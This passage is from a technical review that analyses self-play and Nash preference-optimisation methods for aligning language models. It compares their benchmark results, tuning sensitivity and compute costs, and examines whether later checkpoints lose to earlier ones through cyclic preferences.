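| MPO, round 2 | −8.96 | −0.87 | 69.9 / 10.8 / 19.3% |
| MPO, round 3 | −11.38 | −3.86 | 79.5 / 9.6 / 10.9% |
| No self-play, same number of prompts | −4.18 | 6.41 | 30.1 / 15.7 / 54.2% |
| MPO-RT, round 3 | −4.81 | – | – |

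Safety improved in every round on all three measures. The GPT-4o percentages all correspond to counts out of 83, so that test was probably small, but the rise from 52% to 80% is too large to be chance.

Wang and colleagues attribute the poor result without self-play to overfitting against a single opponent. The formula for the frozen opponent suggests a simpler reason. With a fixed magnet, the total step cannot exceed 1/τ, however long training lasts, while three rounds allow three such steps. The costs fit this explanation, because the model without self-play ended close to where MPO was after one round. A model that had overfitted to its opponent should also beat that opponent often, but more than half the comparisons with the starting model were ties.

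An ablation in the same paper kept the reference fixed throughout, and MPO clearly outperformed this version. Like COMAL's lead over INPO on Qwen, this result shows a benefit from letting the reference move. It doesn't isolate the stabiliser's effect, because a fixed reference protects against cycling more strongly than a moving one. That would require a run that removed only the magnetic pull, and the researchers report none.

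MPO-RT puts the penalty into the reward instead of the loss. The two versions are equivalent in theory once the step size is adjusted, but MPO-RT finished more than six points worse and barely beat the model without self-play. The researchers also set τ to 0.02 for MPO-RT instead of 0.2, so the comparison does not isolate the form of the penalty, but details that the theory treats as unimportant still had a large effect.

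A second experiment trained Llama-3-8B for four rounds on 30,000 general prompts. The average score on the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard started at 33.16 and was 33.75, 33.72, 33.84 and 33.95 after successive rounds, so most of the small gain came in the first. On MixEval-Hard, which combines real user queries with questions from existing benchmarks, MPO beat both iterative DPO and PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. But MPO learned from a preference model and the other two from a reward model, so the methods differed in their source of feedback as well as their algorithm.

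### ONPO and the next opponent

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, introduced ONPO, which has no fixed reference. Its two-part update reduces to

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp( η · [2 · P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y ≻ π_{t−1})] )

If a response's win rate rose from 50% to 60% over the last round, the update treats it as 70%. This counteracts the rotation in a cyclic game by giving weight early to the response that will soon do well. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) uses the same extrapolation in a four-player game designed for uncertain preferences.

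The preprint guaranteed convergence only for the average iterate. The NeurIPS version adds a convergence theorem for the last iterate, but that theorem requires a unique Nash policy and η of at most 1/8. The experiments used η = 100, which is 800 times that limit.

Zhang and colleagues say their benchmark results agree with ONPO's better bound on the duality gap, which is 4√D/T after T rounds, where D is the largest possible KL divergence from the starting policy. But the bound is uninformative for a three-round run, because the gap can never exceed 1. With T = 3, the bound falls below 1 only if D is less than 0.56, and D is at least 0.69 even with just two possible responses.

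The team trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 for three rounds and a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B for five. As in the INPO experiments, they used a preference model to run a knockout tournament among eight responses to each prompt.

| Method | AlpacaEval LC, Mistral | Arena-Hard, Mistral | AlpacaEval LC, Llama | Arena-Hard, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 32.0% | 22.2% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| SPPO | 33.1% | 24.5% | 38.5% | 32.9% |
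| INPO | 35.3% | 25.3% | 44.2% | 37.0% |
| ONPO | 42.8% | 29.7% | 48.6% | 36.4% |

ONPO's LC win rate is 7.5 points higher than INPO's on Mistral and 4.4 points higher on Llama. The paper's figures of 21.2% and 9.9% are relative improvements. With 805 prompts, the standard error of each difference is about 2.4 points if the two scores are independent, so only the Mistral result is fairly strong. On Arena-Hard, ONPO scores higher than INPO on Mistral and slightly lower on Llama.

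Variation between experiments is another reason for caution. SPPO scored 38.5% here but 32.8% in the team's INPO paper, which also started from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B. That difference is larger than ONPO's lead over INPO on the same model. A different number of rounds might explain it.

INPO is the method most similar to ONPO, but they differ in more than optimism. INPO pulls the policy towards a fixed reference, which ONPO does not do. ONPO also trains two models on the same pairs in every round. The first is an auxiliary policy that takes an ordinary mirror-descent step. The second starts from the auxiliary policy, takes the same step again, and becomes the next policy. After three rounds of data, the released model has taken the equivalent of four steps, with the last batch counted twice. The natural control is INPO with τ = 0 and a second pass over its last batch, because if it matched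 ONPO, the extra training would explain ONPO's lead.

The prompts also changed every round, so the model never had two successive sets of win rates for the same prompt. Any extrapolation from one round to the next had to rely on generalisation across prompts. The reported scores are for final models, so they cannot show whether INPO or SPPO oscillated during training.

### Nash Prox and the moving copy

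A proximal-point update measures win rates against the policy it is about to produce:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(τ/(τ+s)) · π_t(y)^(s/(τ+s)) · exp( P(y ≻ π_{t+1})/(τ+s) )

Here τ is the pull towards the fixed reference and s the pull towards the previous policy. Because π_{t+1} appears on both sides, each update is a small game to solve, but the extra pull makes that game easier than the original. Extragradient methods approximate the same update with two ordinary steps. One of them, Mirror Prox, appears in the title of the first version of the Nash Prox paper, *Accelerating Nash Learning from Human Feedback via Mirror Prox* (2025).

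The table gives the calculated change in a small deviation from the Nash policy in the three-response game when nothing pulls the policy towards a fixed reference. The proximal method uses a step size of 1/s.

| Exact update | Change per update at η = 1 | Settles for η below |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent | +2.2% | never |
| Optimistic | −2.3% | 2.8 |
| Extragradient | −2.1% | 4.8 |
| Proximal point | −2.1% | no limit |

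The magnetic, optimistic and proximal-point updates work almost equally well when the steps are small. Only the exact proximal-point update still converges with large steps, but unlike the other two, it cannot be computed directly by a program.

Tiapkin and colleagues approximate the proximal step in Nash Prox by taking gradient steps on an IPO-style loss. They replace π_t with a target network whose parameters are a moving average of the policy's. The target moves more slowly as training goes on, and the schedules they tried correspond to about 3 to 33 proximal steps per run. Like EGPO, Nash Prox is designed to solve the regularised game.

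The first test used rock-paper-scissors with τ = 0.01. Both EGPO and Nash Prox followed steadier paths than online IPO. EGPO did better early on and Nash Prox later, although no method improved at every step. In random games with 100 responses and a small neural network as the policy, Nash Prox came closest to the solution on average over 25 runs, and EGPO's trial step was not enough to stabilise training. Moving the target gradually also worked better than replacing it at fixed intervals, as MPO and COMAL do with their references.

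### How much the Gemma result can bear

For the language-model test, Tiapkin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B and then trained it in one pass over about 80,200 prompts. The model generated fresh responses for each of about 2,505 updates rather than in separate rounds. A 2-billion-parameter preference model supplied the labels, and Gemma 3 27B judged the results, seeing each pair of responses in both orders.

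| Match | First method's win rate |
|---|---|
| Nash Prox against the starting model | 94.3% (±1.0) |
| Nash Prox against online IPO | 56.3% (±1.7) |
| Nash Prox against online DPO | 53.4% (±1.7) |
| Online DPO against online IPO | 52.8% (±1.7) |

The lead over online DPO is 3.4 points, twice the stated margin. The margins are 99.9% confidence intervals. If they are right, the choice of test prompts and the judge's noise cannot explain the lead.

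The stated margin is hard to reproduce, however. The validation set had about 4,220 prompts, and the researchers discarded the roughly 40% of judgements in which the preferred answer changed with the order. With one response per prompt, that leaves about 2,500 judgements, for which their formula gives a margin of about 3.9 points, wide enough to include 50%. A margin of 1.7 points requires some 13,000 consistent judgements, perhaps from several responses per prompt. But the formula is conservative. Even with 2,500 judgements, the ordinary standard error would be one point, and the lead over 50% would be more than three times that. If the discarded judgements counted as draws, the win rate would fall to about 52%.

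Variation between training runs is a more serious problem. The reported results come from one selected configuration per method, and a lead of 3.4 points is within the two to four points of variation between Calandriello and colleagues' repeated runs. The selection may also have favoured Nash Prox, which had 27 combinations of settings in its search grid compared with nine for each baseline, because its grid included the target's schedule. The same 27B model judged both the selection and the final matches.

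The 56.3% against online IPO is more convincing, and the comparison is closer because Nash Prox is online IPO with a moving target added. But the selected settings also differ. Online IPO used τ = 0.01 and a learning rate about three times as high. Nash Prox used τ = 0.001 for the pull towards the starting model and s = 0.01 for the pull towards the moving target. Its total pull was therefore similar, but its pull towards the starting model was ten times weaker, which allowed it to move further.

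The search grid included an online IPO run with τ = 0.001 and the lower learning rate, which differs from the selected Nash Prox run only in its target. Comparing the two runs head to head would be the cleanest test of the stabiliser, but the paper reports only the best setting for each method. For online IPO that was τ = 0.01, as we would expect if weak regularisation made it unstable.

Online DPO also beat online IPO here, but Calandriello and colleagues found that online IPO won 60.8% of comparisons with online DPO on news summaries. Changing the models, data and tuning therefore shifted the win rate between the same two algorithms by 14 points, four times Nash Prox's lead over online DPO.

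### What each update costs

The table lists the resources that one update or round needs per prompt, as far as the published algorithms and settings determine them. The list of networks excludes the oracle.

| Method | Responses | Comparisons | Networks | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | 2 | 1 | Policy, reference | – |
| Nash-MD | 2 | 1 | Policy, reference | Both networks run for every token of the opponent's response |
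| EGPO | 4–6 | 4 | Policy, reference, saved policy | Trial step, then return to the saved policy |
| MPO | 3 | 2 | Policy, magnet | Four gradient steps per batch |
| Nash Prox | 2 | 1 | Policy, reference, target | – |
| SPPO | 5 | 10 | Policy, previous policy | – |
| INPO | 8 | 11 | Policy, previous policy, reference | – |
| ONPO | 8 | 11 | Policy, auxiliary policy | Two models trained per round |

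EGPO's range depends on whether its two steps share the same pair of responses. MPO uses its third response as a baseline to reduce gradient noise. The larger numbers for SPPO, INPO and ONPO come from how those experiments selected training pairs, and the stabilisers do not require them. INPO's theory, for example, needs only two responses and one comparison. Three rounds of INPO on 60,000 prompts took 480,000 responses and 660,000 comparisons, while the Nash Prox run took about 160,000 responses and 80,000 comparisons.

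Zhang and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that SPPO needs too many comparisons. Estimating one response's win rate to within ten percentage points takes more than 100 yes-or-no comparisons, while ONPO's loss can use a single label per pair. In the experiments, however, SPPO worked with only five responses per prompt, and ONPO used slightly more comparisons than SPPO did.

Optimistic updates need little extra computation only when the win rates are available as numbers. In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, the program works on a fixed set of m responses and stores the previous gradient, so each iteration requires little more than two multiplications by an m × m matrix. A language model has no such table of win rates, and ONPO uses a second round of training instead.

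Nash Prox adds very little overhead to online IPO. The target network needs memory but no gradients, and the memory is negligible with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of the whole network. Each run took about 11 hours on two A100 GPUs, plus a third GPU for the preference model, or about 33 GPU-hours. The baselines took about as long. One of COMAL's 18-round runs took about 800 GPU-hours.

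Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD and EGPO out of the Gemma experiment because they estimated that each configuration would take about 1,000 GPU-hours, some thirty times as many as Nash Prox. Nothing in the table explains so large a difference. For Nash-MD, they attribute it to blending two models' predictions at every token, which requires roughly twice the computation and may also rule out the fast generation software that the other methods used. EGPO is slow because its published code repeatedly moves the optimiser's data off the GPU and back. Both are limits of current implementations, and better code could remove much of the extra GPU time.

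The omission leaves Nash Prox untested against any other stabilised solver on a language model. A developer could also spend the money on sampling more responses instead. In Wang and colleagues' comparison on MixEval-Hard, iterative DPO without a stabiliser improved when it chose from eight responses per prompt rather than four.

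## How much the settings matter

The search grid for Nash Prox had three times as many combinations of settings as the grids for its baselines, and COMAL changed its step size partway through training. If settings alone can change scores by several points, leads like theirs may come more from tuning than from the solver. Three studies give an idea of how large this effect is by varying the step size η in the loss, the pull towards a reference, and the optimiser's learning rate, which limits how far one gradient step moves the network's parameters.

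### INPO over an eightfold range of step sizes

Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with INPO three times at each of four step sizes. Every run had three rounds of 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and a reward model supplied the labels. They repeated the sweep with their own method, DENPO. The table gives the mean and standard deviation across runs. GPT-4o-mini was the judge on both benchmarks.

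| 1/η | INPO, AlpacaEval LC | INPO, Arena-Hard | DENPO, AlpacaEval LC | DENPO, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0075 (default) | 53.7 ± 0.4% | 50.8 ± 1.9% | 52.0 ± 1.3% | 50.7 ± 2.1% |
| 0.00375 | 52.1 ± 2.6% | 48.6 ± 2.0% | 52.6 ± 3.1% | 53.1 ± 2.2% |
| 0.001875 | 46.3 ± 2.9% | 38.7 ± 2.4% | 57.6 ± 2.9% | 51.4 ± 3.0% |
| 0.0009375 | 30.2 ± 2.4% | 17.7 ± 5.4% | 58.3 ± 1.0% | 55.1 ± 2.2% |

The starting model scored 34.8% on AlpacaEval and 36.4% on Arena-Hard. INPO scored about two points lower with double the default step size, a difference that could be due to chance. With a step eight times the default, all three runs ended below the starting model on every benchmark.

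The sweep also changed ητ, the weight that pulls INPO towards the starting model, from one third at the default to two thirds in the other rows. INPO's loss depends on η and τ only through this weight and the target η/2, so the last three rows differ only in the target, which rises from 133 to 533. Nearly all of the fall happened across those rows, so the larger targets must have caused it.

The trained model's average MT-Bench grade fell from 6.6 to 5.4. Cycling is unlikely with a reward model as the oracle, and the model seems to have suffered general damage instead. Training responses had at most 512 tokens, so a target of 533 requires the winner's log probability to rise by more than one unit per token relative to the loser's. As with DPO and IPO, training can widen this difference by making both responses improbable.

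The sweep also shows that a value of η does not transfer well between experiments. Liu and colleagues started from the same Llama model and found that INPO worked best at 1/η = 0.002 over its first 60,000 prompts. With the same number of prompts and nearly the same value, Nan and colleagues found that INPO had already lost seven points. The two teams used different learning rates, batch sizes, reward models and reference weights.

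### What DENPO adds

DENPO is a practical version of exploratory Nash preference optimisation (ENPO), which adds exploration because INPO learns only about responses its current policy already generates. Nan and colleagues construct a worst-case game in which INPO needs on the order of e^(1/(4τ)) samples to make real progress. At the default τ of 0.0025, that is e^100, or about 10⁴³. But INPO gained 19 points on AlpacaEval from 60,000 prompts, which gives little sign of such an obstacle on that benchmark.

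ENPO provably avoids the exponential cost, though its guarantee covers the best policy of the run and not the last iterate. DENPO keeps two of its ideas in simplified form. The first is an extra term in the loss:

DENPO loss = ( log[π(y)/π(y′)] − log[π_mix(y)/π_mix(y′)] − η · [P̂(y ≻ π_t) − P̂(y′ ≻ π_t)] )² − α · log π(ỹ)

The squared part resembles INPO's loss, but its target is η times an estimated difference in win rates instead of the fixed η/2. To estimate the difference, the oracle compares y and y′ each with the same four responses from the current policy. In the last term, which has weight α, ỹ is another sample from the current policy. This term pulls the new model towards the current policy by rewarding it for keeping that policy's responses probable.

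The second idea is to use a separate model, the explorer, to supply one of the two responses in each pair. After each update, the program trains the explorer with a DPO loss to favour the response whose log probability rose more in that update. The explorer therefore moves in the same direction as the main model's latest update, and can go further if the pull towards the older policy is weak. In theory, this should reveal opponents that the main model has not yet learned to counter.

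At the default step size, DENPO did no better than INPO. Its additions helped only by making larger steps usable. DENPO's best setting beat INPO's best by 4.6 points on AlpacaEval and 4.3 on Arena-Hard. With GPT-4 Turbo as the AlpacaEval judge, the lead was 2.1 points. The 4.6-point lead is about seven times its standard error across runs, while the other two are between two and three times theirs. INPO did best at the smallest step size tested, so an even smaller one might have narrowed the gap.

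DENPO also used more than twice as much computation, about 48 GPU-hours over three rounds against 22 for INPO. To match this, Nan and colleagues continued one default INPO run to round six, where its scores fell to 45.6% on AlpacaEval and 33.8% on Arena-Hard. Six rounds need more prompts than UltraFeedback contains, so this run must have reused some. The Llama runs in the COMAL experiments were also reusing prompts when they collapsed. INPO's best scores across the six rounds were 54.0% and 51.8%, so DENPO led by 3.8 and 2.2 points in the single matched run.

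### Why DENPO tolerates larger steps

One possible reason is that DENPO's targets are smaller on average. Suppose the two candidates and the four comparison responses all come from the same policy, and the reward model only ranks them. One pair in three then has a target of zero, and the average target is η/3, compared with η/2 for every pair in INPO. At the largest step size, however, DENPO's average target would be about 356. INPO lost seven points at a target of 267, so smaller targets can't be the whole explanation.

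The term that keeps the model's own samples probable seems a better candidate, because it directly counteracts the damage that INPO's loss permits. The sweep cannot confirm this, because DENPO also uses an explorer and differs from INPO in its target and how it selects pairs. Adding only the own-sample term to INPO would be a simple test.

Some methods did not improve in every round. INPO's average Arena-Hard score at the default setting fell from 52.4% in round two to 50.8% in round three, a drop no larger than the variation between runs. XPO, an exploratory variant of DPO in the same comparison, scored lower on AlpacaEval in round two and recovered in round three. This dip and recovery is weak evidence of a cycle, because the labels came from the same reward model.

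The best DENPO setting scored lower than INPO on AlpacaEval after the first round but higher after the second and third. A developer who chose between them after one round would have rejected the method that did better in the end.

### A step size 375,000 times the limit

The most aggressive settings in these experiments are far outside the range that theory covers. Liu and colleagues prove that the last iterate of regularised mirror descent, the update that INPO approximates, converges if

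η ≤ τ/(τ² + ½)

In COMAL's runs with 1/η = 0.002, the step size η is 500. Since ητ is one third, τ is 1/1,500, or about 0.00067, and the theorem's limit on η is about 0.0013. The step size is therefore 375,000 times the limit. The theorem and the INPO loss use the same η, so a change of notation does not explain the difference.

With ητ fixed at one third, the condition holds only if τ is at least ½ and η at most ⅔. That requires 1/η to be at least 1.5, fifteen times the largest value the team tried. The theorem for ENPO is similarly strict. It sets η to 2τ/(1 + 4τ²), which is 0.005 at the default τ, while the default runs of INPO and DENPO used an η of 133.

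Such conditions are sufficient for stability but not necessary. In the three-response game, exact updates with ητ = ⅓ settle near the solution for η up to about 3.6. A step size of 500 is about 140 times that limit. An exact update of that size would multiply the odds between two responses by e^50 if their win rates differed by ten percentage points. In a cyclic game, the policy would jump from one response to another.

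Real training stops far short of this. A COMAL round on the larger models was a single epoch over 10,000 prompts in batches of 32, or about 310 gradient steps, with a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. An optimiser such as AdamW moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at most in each step, so a whole round moves no parameter by much more than 0.00016. The smaller Qwen2-1.5B model trained for three epochs per round at the same peak rate, which raises this figure only about threefold.

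Measurements of response variety support this explanation. In *RSPO*, Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) generated 16 responses to each AlpacaEval prompt with SPPO models and measured their overlap using Self-BLEU, a score that approaches 1 when responses are identical. The score rose only from 0.751 after the first round to 0.758 after the third. SPPO's nominal step size is 1,000, so exact updates should have removed most of the variety.

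The INPO sweep shows that η still matters when training is incomplete. AdamW largely cancels the overall size of the gradients, so if every pair stayed far below its target, raising the target would change little. Some pairs probably come close to a target of 67 or 133, and the loss then stops pushing the two responses apart. With a target of 533, pairs may never get close enough for this to happen. If so, a moderate η protects the model by limiting the change on individual pairs, which is a different mechanism from the damping in the convergence theorem.

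### Different ways of pulling towards the reference

The remaining setting is the penalty for moving away from a fixed reference. Regularised self-play policy optimisation (RSPO) adds this penalty, with strength λ, to the SPPO loss. Tang and colleagues tried several penalties while keeping SPPO's prompts, its oracle (PairRM) and its three rounds.

- Reverse KL is the usual penalty. It is large when the policy gives high probability to responses that the reference considers unlikely.
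- Forward KL averages the log ratio over the reference's responses instead, so it penalises a policy that stops producing them.
- Chi-squared divergence uses the probability ratio without the logarithm, which makes large increases much more costly.

The table shows length-controlled (LC) win rates on AlpacaEval after three rounds. The forward-KL row uses λ = 0.1, and the combined row adds a reverse-KL penalty with λ = 0.5 to that.

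| Penalty | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Average length, Llama (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SPPO) | 28.5% | 38.8% | 2,066 |
| Chi-squared | 30.0% | – | – |
| Forward KL | – | 36.6% | 1,948 |
| Reverse KL | 34.2% | 43.7% | 2,504 |
| Forward and reverse KL | 35.4% | 41.8% | 2,465 |

The choice of penalty changed the final score by about seven points on both models. On Gemma-2-2B, reverse KL with λ = 0.1 added only 1.3 points. Stronger forward KL penalties shortened Mistral's answers and lowered its raw win rate, while stronger reverse KL and chi-squared penalties lengthened its answers. The comparison also depends on how the program estimates each penalty. Chi-squared and the importance-sampling estimate of forward KL both need ratios of whole-response probabilities, which can be very large, so Tang and colleagues clipped the ratios at 10.

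Strength matters too, but its effect is hard to separate from noise. With the reverse KL fixed at 0.5 on Mistral, forward-KL weights of 0, 0.01 and 0.1 gave LC win rates of 34.2%, 32.2% and 35.4%. Nothing in the theory suggests that a weight of 0.01 should do worse than both 0 and 0.1, so differences of two or three points here may be due to chance.

The reverse-KL version has a simple interpretation. The program estimates this penalty as the squared log ratio between policy and reference, so the loss is a sum of two squares. Its exact minimum is

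π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1/(1+λ)) · π_ref(y)^(λ/(1+λ)) · exp( η/(1+λ) · P(y ≻ π_t) )

With λ = 0.5, the reference has a weight of one third, as in INPO's usual setting, and the step size falls by a third. In the first round, the current policy and the reference are the same model, so the smaller step is the only difference from SPPO. It had little effect, with reverse KL leading SPPO by 0.7 points on Mistral and trailing it by 0.7 on Llama after that round. The final leads of about five or six points appeared later, once the pull toward the reference had a separate effect.

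This is stronger evidence for a fixed reference than the one-point difference in the revised INPO experiment, but it does not show that the pull towards the reference prevented cycling. Tang and colleagues attribute the benefit to less over-optimisation of PairRM. When they continued plain SPPO on Mistral to nine rounds, its length-controlled win rate peaked at 29.2% in round three and ended at 24.5%. The raw win rate stayed between 28% and 31%, while the average answer grew from 2,051 to 3,402 characters. Longer answers account for much of the decline in the length-controlled win rate.

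Tuning could also explain part of RSPO's lead, because RSPO was tuned over penalties and strengths while SPPO kept its default settings. With PairRM as judge, the best RSPO-trained Mistral model beat SPPO in 57% of comparisons but only tied with SimPO, a method that trains offline and doesn't solve a game.

### The optimiser's learning rate

Tsai and colleagues tried learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁶ in the first round or epoch of each experiment, then kept the better one. The choice changed the win rate against GPT-4-0613 by 5 to 10 points. The number of sampled responses and the minimum score margin had much less effect.

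This learning rate is separate from the step size in the theory, although Rosset and colleagues call both η and its rescaled version a learning rate. Tsai and colleagues kept the coefficient in the DPO loss, which plays the role of 1/η, at 0.1 throughout, so their search did not test how sensitive DNO is to the mirror-descent step size.

Choosing the rate after one round also favours settings that improve quickly, though slower ones may do better later. The DENPO and RSPO results show this risk. For example, RSPO's best versions on all three base models were slightly behind SPPO after the first round but ahead after the third. Tsai and colleagues warn that their reported scores are optimistic if they chose the rate on the same evaluation.

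Much of the stability of these runs comes from ordinary limits on training: a small learning rate, few passes over each prompt and targets that are not too large. A pull towards the reference model also helps in some runs.

### Settings compared with solvers

The table puts the effects of settings next to differences between solvers. The measures are not identical, so only the rough sizes are comparable.

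| What changes | Measure | Spread in points |
|---|---|---|
| INPO's step size, twofold | AlpacaEval LC | 1.6 |
| INPO's step size, eightfold | AlpacaEval LC | 23.5 |
| DENPO's step size, eightfold | AlpacaEval LC | 6.3 |
| RSPO's penalty, including none, on Mistral | AlpacaEval LC | 6.9 |
| DNO's learning rate, tenfold | Win rate against GPT-4-0613 | 5–10 |
| Iterative IPO, INPO or COMAL, on Llama | AlpacaEval | 2.9 |
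| Iterative IPO, INPO or COMAL, on Llama | Arena-Hard | 2.8 |
| EGPO or mirror descent, best checkpoints | Win rate against the reference | 4.6 |
| DENPO or INPO, best settings | AlpacaEval LC | 4.6 |

The 23.5-point spread exaggerates the problem, because any developer who checked the results would reject the worst setting. Among settings a developer might reasonably keep, the spread is roughly two to seven points, about the same as the differences between solvers. Leaving the baseline untuned can therefore produce a lead as large as most of those reported for stabilised methods.

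A lead of this size is convincing only if each method has had its own search over settings and several training runs. Of the language-model comparisons described so far, only DENPO's and the online IPO experiments of Calandriello and colleagues meet both conditions. In the online IPO experiments, the blended opponent made no measurable difference. DENPO had an advantage only at step sizes that its baseline could not use.

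## Do later models lose to earlier ones?

To find out whether a model circles, researchers have to play the checkpoints of a single run against each other. Fairer tuning would make comparisons between solvers more convincing, but it would not show whether a model circles.

### Every checkpoint against every other

In a full round robin, all the checkpoints of a run answer the same held-out prompts, and one judge compares the answers from every pair of checkpoints. The training oracle is the natural judge, because a circling policy would follow that oracle's preferences.

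If a policy circles close to the Nash policy of a three-response game, a newer checkpoint beats an older one when it is less than half a lap ahead, and loses when it is between half a lap and a full lap ahead. In the three-response game of Liu and colleagues, with η = 0.3, a newer checkpoint would first lose to an older one after about 50 updates. In a shorter run, newer checkpoints always beat older ones even though the policy is circling.

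To measure how cyclic the results are, convert each win rate to log-odds:

s(A, B) = log( P(A ≻ B) / [1 − P(A ≻ B)] )

If every model had a single score and the Bradley–Terry formula held, s(A, B) would be the difference between two scores, and the log-odds around any loop would add up to zero. For three models, the excess divides equally among the matches:

cyclic part = ⅓ · [ s(A, B) + s(B, C) + s(C, A) ]

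Subtracting this from each term leaves the ranking part, which consists of differences between scores. With more models, a model's score is its average log-odds against all of them, with its log-odds against itself counted as zero. The cyclic part is what remains after subtracting the score differences from the log-odds. Near 50%, a change of 0.04 in log-odds corresponds to one percentage point.

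A cycle needs all three terms in the loop to have the same sign, so a cyclic part produces a cycle only if it outweighs the differences in strength.

A simpler measure counts the cycles directly. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a classical formula for this. If model i beats w_i of the other n − 1 models, then

number of three-model cycles = n(n−1)(n−2)/6 − Σ w_i(w_i − 1)/2

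With 805 prompts, each win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The cyclic part of three such matches has a standard error of about 1.0 point if their errors are independent, or about 0.6 points if the judge ranks the same three answers consistently on every prompt, because some of the errors then cancel.

Chance can still produce many apparent cycles. If 18 checkpoints were equally good and every match were an independent coin toss, about 204 of the 816 possible trios would form a cycle. A convincing cycle therefore needs a clear result in each of its three matches.

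A three-round run produces four models, counting the starting one, so it needs only six matches, or 4,830 comparisons. Eighteen checkpoints need 153 matches, or about 123,000 comparisons. Xu and colleagues propose a smaller tournament that pairs each new model with only a few opponents of similar strength. It works well for ranking models, but it could skip the match that would complete a cycle.

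### The few published matches

Published matches between checkpoints of the same run are rare. The SPPO paper reports one set, in which the judge model, PairRM, rated newer versions above older ones for SPPO, iterative DPO and iterative IPO. This rules out a cycle within the three rounds of training, but not a slower one that was less than halfway through.

COMAL provides one match over a longer interval, in which its final Llama model had a 64.2% win rate against what was in effect its own checkpoint from twelve rounds earlier. The paper's training curves are less useful here because they show each checkpoint's average win rate over a set of opponents, and averaging keeps the ranking part of the results but discards the cyclic part.

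In the 42-round experiment on the smaller Qwen model, a later checkpoint probably would have lost to an earlier one. Both INPO runs ended with win rates five to seven points below their best against the same three non-iterative baselines. If the Bradley–Terry formula held, the last model would win about 42% to 44% of comparisons with the best model from its run. Such a loss would be consistent with the overfitting that Liu and colleagues suspect. A cycle would also require each newer model to beat its predecessor, and the paper does not report whether this happened.

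Zhou and colleagues considered it too costly to compare all 60 of their checkpoints, so they selected two per method. They ran 60 matches between checkpoints from different methods and none between checkpoints from the same method. MPO's scores jumped and then fell across its ten checkpoints, and comparing each of those with every other would have taken 45 matches.

Most other teams report scores against a fixed opponent. Fu and Xue measured the decline of iterative DPO against an outside model, and Nan and colleagues plotted benchmark averages for each round. Checkpoint selection can also hide a decline. In the S-SPPO experiments, Chen and colleagues carried forward the checkpoint with the highest PairRM win rate in each round, so the results don't show any deterioration later in the round.

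### Putting the methods in order

In the EGPO experiment, the published matches between methods show no cycles in these judges' preferences among trained models. From best to worst, the order is EGPO, MPO, Nash-MD, mirror descent, ordinary online IPO, Nash-MD-PG and the reference, and every model beats every model from a lower-ranked method. Matches between checkpoints of the same method are missing, but they could not create a three-model cycle, because both checkpoints beat and lost to the same opponents.

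COMAL's four tables also contain no cycle. On Llama, the order from strongest to weakest is COMAL, iterative IPO at 1/η = 0.002, iterative IPO at 0.1, INPO at 0.002, one-pass DPO and one-pass IPO. The starting model and INPO at 0.1 lose to all the models they played. On Qwen2.5-7B, the order is COMAL, iterative IPO, INPO, one-pass IPO, one-pass DPO and the starting model. Several adjacent models are within a point of each other, so the exact order is uncertain.

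Zhou and colleagues nevertheless describe their judge as non-transitive, because MPO beats Nash-MD but has a lower win rate than Nash-MD against the reference. Taken at face value, these results rule out a single score per model, since MPO would need a higher score than Nash-MD to beat it and a lower one to do worse against the reference.

This result violates *strong stochastic transitivity*, the condition that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by at least the larger of those two margins. A cycle would require the reference to beat MPO, but the reference won only 28.1% of their comparisons.

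The table gives the cyclic part for this loop and several others, converted from log-odds to points at 0.04 log-odds per point. A positive value means A did worse against C than expected from the other two matches. The row with three commercial models comes from Xu and colleagues' tournament.

| Models A, B, C | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | Cyclic part, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPO, Nash-MD, reference | 52.7% | 72.9% | 71.9% | 1.3 |
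| MPO, mirror descent, reference | 54.8% | 72.8% | 71.9% | 2.0 |
| MPO, Nash-MD, mirror descent | 52.7% | 53.6% | 54.8% | 0.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus | 50% | 68% | 72% | −1.6 |
| COMAL, INPO (1/η = 0.01), starting model (Qwen2-1.5B) | 55.2% | 77.0% | 74.5% | 2.9 |
| COMAL, one-pass IPO, starting model (Qwen2.5-7B) | 78.6% | 91.4% | 90.7% | 11.6 |
| COMAL, one-pass IPO, starting model (Llama) | 78.4% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 13.6 |

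The 1.3-point deviation for MPO and Nash-MD has a standard error of about one point if all the comparisons were independent, and possibly more because the test used only 100 prompts. The deviation among three unrelated commercial models is about as large.

Both of the larger MPO values depend on MPO's match against the reference. Among the best models of EGPO, MPO, Nash-MD and mirror descent, no loop has a cyclic part above 0.5 points, so one unusually low measurement of MPO against the reference could explain the whole effect.

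The oracle in COMAL's Llama and Qwen2.5-7B experiments ranks all responses to a prompt consistently, so the large values there must come from sampling error or from averaging over prompts, and 13.6 points is far too large for sampling error. Log-odds also stretch differences between win rates near 0% or 100%. One percentage point changes the log-odds by 0.04 at a win rate of 50% and by 0.11 at 90%. On Llama, the gap between win rates of 93.0% and 90.4% is only 21 of 805 prompts.

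Averaging win rates over prompts can produce a cyclic part even when the Bradley–Terry formula holds exactly on every prompt. Suppose three models are equal on half the prompts, and on the other half A leads B and B leads C by 3 in log-odds, so that A leads C by 6. The average win rates are 72.6% for A over B and for B over C, but only 74.9% for A over C, because a win rate cannot exceed 100% on any prompt. The cyclic part is about seven points. It is easy to interpret only for matches near 50%.

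### How often judges and people prefer in circles

A stabiliser damps rotation, which occurs only if the oracle's preferences contain cycles. The table shows how often different judges' preferences formed a cycle among three answers to the same prompt. The figures for long-form answers come from *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences between detailed answers.

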